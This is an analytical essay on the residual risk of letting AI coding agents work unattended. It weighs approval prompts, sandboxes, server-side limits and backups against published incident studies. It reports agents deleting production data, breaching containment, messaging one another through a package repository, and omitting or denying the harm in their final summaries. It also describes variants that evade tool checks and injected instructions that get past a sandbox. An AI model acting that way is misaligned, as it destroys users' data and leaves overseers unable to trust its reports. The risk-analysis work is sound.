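Approval prompts work poorly against slow spending because no single moment looks wrong. A prompt showing the price might have stopped the agent from creating the oversized Azure database, but after that there was no further request to approve. A company can instead ask for approval whenever the running total passes a set amount, such as $20. Among developers who had stepped in because an agent used too much time or money, 63% wanted this kind of check-in.

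Approval works best, then, for acts that are rare, easy to recognise and hard to undo, such as publishing, paying and deleting.

### Two hundred actions a day

Suppose the agent on the example laptop takes 200 actions in an eight-hour day. Four of them, or 2%, have effects outside the laptop or can't be undone: a push to the code host, a message to a customer, a change to a cloud setting and a deletion outside the project. The other 196 are reads, edits and tests inside a sandbox.

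Yan's participants spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or 7.9 seconds each. Combining that with Zhao's rates gives the developer's daily load:

| When the harness asks | Prompts a day | Time spent answering | Average gap between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every action | 200 | 26 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| Before every change (53.31%) | 107 | 14 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Before changes not approved in advance (28.54%) | 57 | 7.5 minutes | 8.4 minutes |
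| Only before the 2% | 4 | 32 seconds | 2 hours |

The prompts in the first three rows take up more of a developer's time than the answering time alone. Yan's prompts described everyday actions in plain language, and a shell command may take longer to understand. The figures also leave out the time a developer needs to get back to other work, which matters a great deal when the next prompt is two minutes away.

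Frequent prompts also reduce attention. If the 200 prompts come in one long session and a dangerous command is equally likely at any point, the rates from Anthropic's study imply that a developer would catch 17% of the dangerous commands in the first 50 prompts and 5% of those in the other 150, or 8% overall. With four prompts a day, the rate would stay near 17%. The developer would still miss most dangerous commands, so they have to use some of the time saved to check each command more carefully.

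Spending two minutes on each of the four prompts takes eight minutes a day, less than a third of the time that 200 quick answers take. Two minutes is enough to read a short diff or check a recipient. Giving all 200 prompts the same attention would take six hours and 40 minutes.

Something also has to identify the four actions that should wait for approval. If a classifier does this and misses 17% of such actions, the developer gets no prompt for the ones it misses. A fixed boundary, such as a sandbox without a network connection or a service that holds every deletion, is more dependable where one exists.

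Even four prompts can cause a long delay if nobody is there to answer them. An agent that reaches the first one at eleven at night may do nothing until morning, unless the harness lets it work on another part of the task. A developer who expects this will be tempted to approve everything before going to bed.

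## How much risk remains, on the evidence

Whether a developer can sensibly let an agent run overnight depends on the residual risk, the expected harm that remains once a given set of controls is in place. For a single task it is

R = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …

where each p is the chance of one kind of harm under those controls, and each L is the loss if it happens. A company can often estimate the losses, for instance from the number of customers in a table. The chances are much harder to estimate, and most published evidence bears on them only indirectly.

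### Incidents with no attacker

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected 253 incidents involving AI agents that first became public between January 2025 and October 2026. They then rebuilt many of the incidents as experiments, using a system called ROGUE-AI.

They checked each record against the most detailed source they could open. They corrected 76 records and found two that conflicted with their sources. In one, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. After these checks, 199 incidents qualified as harm caused by an action the agent chose.

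Only 72 of the 199 describe harm that happened outside tests and demonstrations. Another 89 are attacks that researchers demonstrated on a released product, 28 come from AI companies' evaluations, and 10 come from reports on attack campaigns. Prompt injection accounts for 76 of the 89 demonstrations but only 2 of the 72 real incidents, and 62 of those 72 involved no attacker.

Data loss was the most common real-world harm, with 32 incidents. There were 10 incidents each of data disclosure and containment breach, in which an agent escapes the environment meant to contain it. In 23 incidents, the agent acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong database or folder. In 21, including PixelLeak, it took a serious step that a human process would have limited or held for confirmation.

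Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while incidents with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59. Wider use of agents could explain the increase, even if agents go wrong at the same rate as before.

### Rebuilding an incident without its cause

A news report usually names a cause, but it can't show that the harm would not have happened otherwise. Wang and colleagues test this by building each incident twice. One copy contains the hazard that the report blames. The other, called a matched control, is the same except that it lacks the hazard. The effect of the hazard is then

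τ = P(harm with the hazard) − P(harm without it)

In the best-known case of 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's production database during a code freeze, when nobody should change anything. According to the report, the cause was a database that development work shared with the live site. In the rebuilt version, a user asks the agent to repair a broken search page. The project's tests recreate a table in the production database, so an agent that runs them to check its repair wipes 1,206 records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. A program inspects the data afterwards, because agents often misreport what they did.

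Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. But in a longer series, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna kept the records in all 60 sessions.

Wang and colleagues built 108 such replications from 96 incidents and ran five models from four companies on them. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard, and in at most 1% of sessions without it. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between models only 2%. A company would therefore probably gain more from moving its tests off the production database than from changing models, at least among these five. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of sessions on the 63 replications it could run, compared with 15% to 35% for the others.

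When a current model meets a hazard of this kind, it fails to avoid it about a quarter of the time. These percentages don't measure the chance that an agent will do harm on an ordinary day, because every replication is based on a task that has already ended badly and places the hazard in the agent's normal path.

ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89% of replications, but the five current models reproduced only 57 of the 108. The others required older or weaker models, or changes such as allowing more time or adding a product detail missing from the original report. The $441,000 wallet transfer, for example, recurred only with an old, small model, so some famous accidents may no longer happen with current models. But in all 30 further runs, GPT-5.6-luna repeated a deletion that followed links out of its folder, the same kind of error as in the junction case.

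AI models also did most of the building and labelling. When a different model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the originals, the two versions agreed in only 6 cases on whether the incident recurred. A replication may test the wrong cause. In the Medicare portal replication, models entered the restricted area through a saved sign-in in 14 of 15 sessions, but OpenAI's email about the real incident described a flaw in the server. The experiment shows that saved sign-ins are dangerous but doesn't establish that one caused the real incident.

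### The files that were only placeholders

Wang and colleagues also tested two released products, to check that the results didn't depend on their own simple harness. They ran Codex with GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 through ten destructive incidents, three times each, with approval prompts off. Neither product did any harm in nine of the incidents, but both lost files in every run of the other one.

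In that incident, a user asked Claude Cowork to reorganise some documents. Apple's iCloud can save disk space by keeping a file's contents on its servers and leaving a placeholder on the laptop. The agent copied the placeholders to a new folder and then deleted the originals, leaving the user with empty files. The placeholders had passed a check that compared the copies with the originals. The server had the real contents, but syncing normally deletes them there too.

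The matched controls lost no files, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 no longer makes this mistake. But people reorganise folders by copying files and removing the originals, so nobody would have thought to forbid it.

Agents can miss such a hazard even after reading evidence of it. In 64 of 164 harmful sessions from two of the models, the agent had already read something that revealed the danger, such as a list of files with a size of zero. In all 164 sessions, the agent acted without first naming the danger.

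Wang and colleagues then attached to each tool result a note stating the hazard and its consequence, for instance that the tests delete the production database. They tested this on the replications where each model most often did harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then did harm in 1 of 40 sessions, and the other models in at most 62%. With a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard, the rate stayed between 83% and 98%. Repeating the user's rule left it at 67% to 80%. Warnings can therefore greatly reduce harm, but only if someone knows about the hazard and can write one.

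### Which defences worked

About half of the replications also ran with defences, taken from the incident report or from the vendor's later repair. For some, Wang and colleagues wrote an adaptive variant, which does the same harm in a different form to get past the defence. Adding up their results for the five models gives these totals:

| Defence | Sessions with harm | Sessions with harm in the adaptive variant |
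|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Tool-layer checks | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Data-flow tracking | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |

Tool-layer checks are the closest match to server-side limits. They include scoped credentials and spending caps. They also include allowlists and deny-lists that may run on the agent's own machine, so this row doesn't measure server-side limits alone. Each model did harm in 3 to 7 of its 144 to 154 sessions with these checks.

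The checks did much worse when the action changed form. One check scanned outgoing messages for account balances but didn't scan attached files, and the variant was a request to send the balances as an attachment. A service that refuses to delete a storage volume is harder to get round in this way, because it checks the operation itself instead of a description of it. The 28% figure is therefore probably too pessimistic for deletions and about right for leaks, where a server can check only text.

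Confirmation got a perfect score because the simulated user approved only actions that the task had asked for, and never got tired or distracted. Anthropic's paid human testers refused just 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. The perfect score therefore shows only how much human confirmation could stop under ideal conditions.

It is also unclear whether asking for confirmation makes agents finish fewer tasks. GPT-5.6-luna finished a smaller share of tasks with confirmation (7 of 27) than without any defence (94 of 234). The other four models finished a larger share with confirmation. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, finished 21 of 27 with it and 154 of 234 without any defence. The two groups contained different tasks, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of asking for confirmation.

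### Why public reports can't give rates

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is a larger catalogue than ROGUE-AI's, with 487 records compiled from 17 kinds of source. It separates realised harm, where a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrated harm, where somebody showed that an attack could work. Only 184 records describe realised harm. Researchers' demonstrations and disclosures to vendors supplied 285 of the records, and only 5 of those describe realised harm. Counting every record as an incident would therefore greatly exaggerate the damage agents have done.

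Of the registry's 81 realised harms in which a generative AI system took the action, 34 (42%) had no adversary, whereas Wang and colleagues put the share at 86% in ROGUE-AI. The two catalogues cover different periods, and ROGUE-AI counts attack campaigns separately from harm in the wild. Accidents make up a large share of both, but whether they are the majority depends on the counting rules.

Neither catalogue counts the sessions that went well, so neither can show how often agents go wrong. The same is true of the GitHub reports studied by Zhong and colleagues and by Al Hasan and Biswas, and of Khan's budget overruns.

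Public reports reveal even less about how well controls work. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) expresses the problem as

e = a × b

where a is the chance that an agent attempts something outside its permitted scope on a given try, b is the chance that the environment lets the attempt through, and e is the chance that it takes effect. A good server-side limit lowers b. But people write reports about attempts that succeeded. The paper examined 22 incidents and found none that gave the number of blocked attempts, so a company can't learn from them whether a limit stops nine attempts in ten or one in ten. Kumar and colleagues likewise found no information about how the controls performed in 390 of their 487 records.

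The catalogue's contents also depend on who publishes. Among the records where a generative system acted, 24% describe realised harm, but the share rises to 40% when records from the ten most frequent source websites are excluded. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the research organisation METR, covers 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, and scores each for overreach and deception. Most come from METR's own tests or from documents that AI companies published. In 25 cases the agent both overreached and deceived, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all the incidents. This is reassuring about discovering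 harm, but detection can't undo a leak, and the collection leaves out accidents.

### Where a control could have stopped the harm

To judge server-side limits properly, someone would have to work out which control could have stopped each incident. Several studies do something similar, but none separates a refusal by the receiving service from a check on the developer's machine.

*The CASE Framework* (2026) comes closest to showing how much risk remains. It assigns each incident to the first layer of control that, working properly, would have interrupted it. That is usually the layer around the agent, which includes narrow permissions and automatic cut-offs. The paper acknowledges that its rule favours this layer. It also finds that 83% of the incidents assigned there involved a failure in engineering operations as well, so tighter permissions alone might have left part of the problem unsolved.

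*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) codes 52 incidents by whether a harness with several layers of defence would have prevented, reduced or missed the harm. The coding treats the layers as a group, so it can't show how much any one of them contributes.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) is more specific, though it covers only nine incidents. It checks each against possible rules on approvals, scope, payments and recipients, and explains what the rules would miss. In one incident, an agent got the path to the user's home directory wrong and ran rm on it. A rule can require approval for the exact command but can't determine which files the command will delete. In another, OpenAI's agents used a package repository, meant for downloading software, to send one another messages. An allowlist would have let this through because the repository was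 on it. A rule that allowed only reading could have caught it.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) has by far the largest sample, 1,213 incidents involving AI of all kinds. In 972 of them nothing stopped the system, and in 340 of those somebody had a way to stop it and didn't use it. But Perez studies halting whole systems, such as cars and chatbots, rather than refusing single actions, and only about a tenth of the incidents involve agentic systems of any kind. The two AI models that did the initial classification agreed only 60% of the time on whether a stop had been possible.

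Sorting incidents more accurately would require better records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that existing databases don't systematically collect the information needed to identify an incident's cause.

### Four harms and four controls

The following table is therefore a judgement based on how the controls work, not a measurement. "Prevents" means the control, if set up correctly, stops the harm however the agent behaves. "Bounds" means it limits the size or frequency of the harm.

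| Harm | Server-side limits | Sandbox | Human gate | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks | Bounds, by limiting what the agent can read | Bounds, by closing unlisted destinations | Bounds, if the approver notices what is going out | Does nothing |
| Damage to local files | Does nothing | Prevents it outside the project folder, does nothing inside | Bounds, if the approver can see which files will change | Bounds, to the work since the last copy |
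| Permitted actions | Bounds payments, does nothing about faulty code | Does nothing | Bounds, if the reviewer spots the fault | Bounds damage to code and data, does nothing about payments |
| Spending | Bounds, through quotas and caps | Does nothing about remote services | Bounds, with a check-in at a set total | Does nothing |

Only one entry in the table is "Prevents." Server-side limits would have that rating if the table had a row for destructive calls such as the one at PocketOS. The human gate would have it more often if approvers were as reliable as the simulated approver in ROGUE-AI.

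### Illustrative losses on the example laptop

Prices make it easier to compare the controls. The figures below are invented for illustration, apart from the hourly cost of the cloud servers, which comes from the DN42 scan. Suppose that each kind of harm happens once on the example laptop:

- The agent leaks the customer table. Each of its 50,000 records costs the company $10 if it becomes public, and $1 if only colleagues without a right to it can read it. With an export limit, the agent gets 1,000 records before somebody notices.
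- The agent deletes the home directory, which is worth $10,000 to the developer. This includes three days of unpushed work, worth $2,400.
- The agent's repair to the billing code undercharges customers by $2,000 a day for five days.
- The agent leaves cloud servers running over a 60-hour weekend, at $272 an hour without a quota or $3 an hour with one.

The sandbox is the container from the earlier example, with the project folder shared and a broker that holds only the work credentials.

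| Illustrative loss | No controls | Server-side limits only | Sandbox only | Both | Both, with hourly backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | $500,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Local files | $10,000 | $10,000 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $100 |
| Billing fault | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Cloud servers | $16,320 | $180 | $16,320 | $180 | $180 |
| Total | $536,320 | $30,180 | $78,720 | $13,580 | $11,280 |

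With these prices, server-side limits lower the total more than the sandbox does, mainly because the export limit shrinks the leak. The order would reverse if the developer valued the home directory at $200,000, since the total with server-side limits alone would be $220,180 and the sandbox total would stay the same.

The billing fault accounts for most of the remaining loss in the last column, and none of these controls affects it. If a colleague caught half of such faults in review, the average loss from them would fall from $10,000 to $5,000, a larger saving than the backup provides.

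The totals assume that everything goes wrong once, so they are not expected losses. Calculating expected losses would require the probability of each failure, which the incident reports can't supply.

### Could a sandbox replace server-side limits?

There are good reasons to rely on the sandbox. Administrators have to set server-side limits separately on every service, and can do so only on services the company controls. A sandbox covers everything at once, including the developer's photographs and personal cloud account. An agent with no credentials and no network can't delete a database anywhere. In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization*, an open route to the internet from a supposedly isolated environment played a part in 19 of the 22 incidents, and better isolation would have closed that route.

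This argument assumes that the agent can do its work inside the sandbox. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested this on small repository tasks, some with hostile instructions planted in the files. With a strict sandbox, none of the attacks caused harm. But the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in one set of tasks and 12 of 24 in a larger one, because the sandbox blocked every legitimate upload.

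The argument also assumes that whatever the sandbox lets out is harmless. Singh and Srinivasa restored the uploads by having a program outside the sandbox deliver approved requests. The attacks then worked too, because this program checked each request's address but not its contents. They added a check for any complete line from a file of secrets. The check stopped the attacks in the first set, but two in the larger set got past it by sending a secret's value without the name in front of it. The study is small and used a single model, so it can't show how often this would happen. But the weakness comes from the design and would remain with a better model.

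A sandbox can make some server-side limits unnecessary for the agent inside it if a broker offers that agent only narrow actions, such as adding a web domain at PocketOS. But a limit at the service also covers three cases that the sandbox doesn't: a thief who has copied the token, a colleague who runs an agent without a sandbox, and a developer who types the wrong command.

The sandbox boundary can also fail, because sandboxes sometimes have flaws and developers make exceptions when a build fails. On the example laptop, a quota would cut the weekend's cloud bill from $16,320 to $180 whether or not the sandbox was working. A company can do without server-side limits when the agent's task requires no outside service, but few tasks on that laptop are like this.

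### Could the agent work unattended?

Supporters of unattended work can accept that some harm gets past server-side limits and still argue that this harm is small and that the work brings a benefit every night. Data loss is the most common harm in practice. Deny policies and delayed deletion address the loss of data that a service holds, and quotas address ruinous bills. Codex and Claude Code, running without approval prompts, did no harm in nine of the ten destructive incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt.

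*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team whose three developers had turned off approvals for their agents on machines with credentials for production databases. Two of the agents deleted tables in production, both of them scratch tables that the developers had just made and intended to rebuild, so the deletions were authorised and harmless. The paper treats this as a narrow escape because nothing in place would have protected a table that mattered. Supporters of the argument propose holding every deletion for two days, which would have protected such a table.

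The argument has four premises:

1. The limits cover every service that the agent can reach.
2. The harms that get past them are small or reversible.
3. Those harms are rare.
4. Somebody notices a problem while there is still time to reverse it.

On an ordinary laptop, a company's server-side limits don't cover everything, because they have no effect on the developer's personal accounts. Companies can make the limits cover everything by keeping personal logins off the machine, or at least away from the agent.

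Some of the remaining harms are small. A quota keeps spending low, and a faulty repair does little damage if someone reviews it before release. Other harms are more serious because nobody can reverse a leak or recover lost photographs that have no backup.

Nobody knows whether the harms are rare, since the incident reports give no rates.

Harm is harder to notice in time when nobody is watching the agent, and the agent may not mention what it has deleted. In ROGUE-AI's tests, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of the 136 sessions where it did harm. GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49. A developer who reads only the agent's summary in the morning could miss much of the harm, so developers need another alert, such as a notice from the service.

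A company can still work out how rare a harm must be for a night of unattended work to be worth the risk. If the work saves S and the harm costs L, the chance of the harm per night must be below S/L. Suppose the work saves $200 and a leak could expose the whole customer table at a cost of $500,000. The chance of that leak must then be below 1 in 2,500. With the export limit, the leak costs $10,000, so its chance must be below 1 in 50.

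A company can test only one of these thresholds. After n nights without a leak, it can be about 95% confident that the chance per night is below 3/n. Showing that the chance is below 1 in 50 therefore takes 150 nights, while showing that it is below 1 in 2,500 takes 7,500 nights, or more than 20 years. The company has to check its logs to confirm that those nights had no leaks, and it has to start again if a new model or a new kind of task changes the odds.

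Server-side limits therefore don't make unattended work safe enough on the example laptop as it stands. Relying on them is much easier to justify if the agent works overnight in a sandbox on invented customer data, with a quota and hourly backups, and its changes are held until a colleague reads them in the morning.
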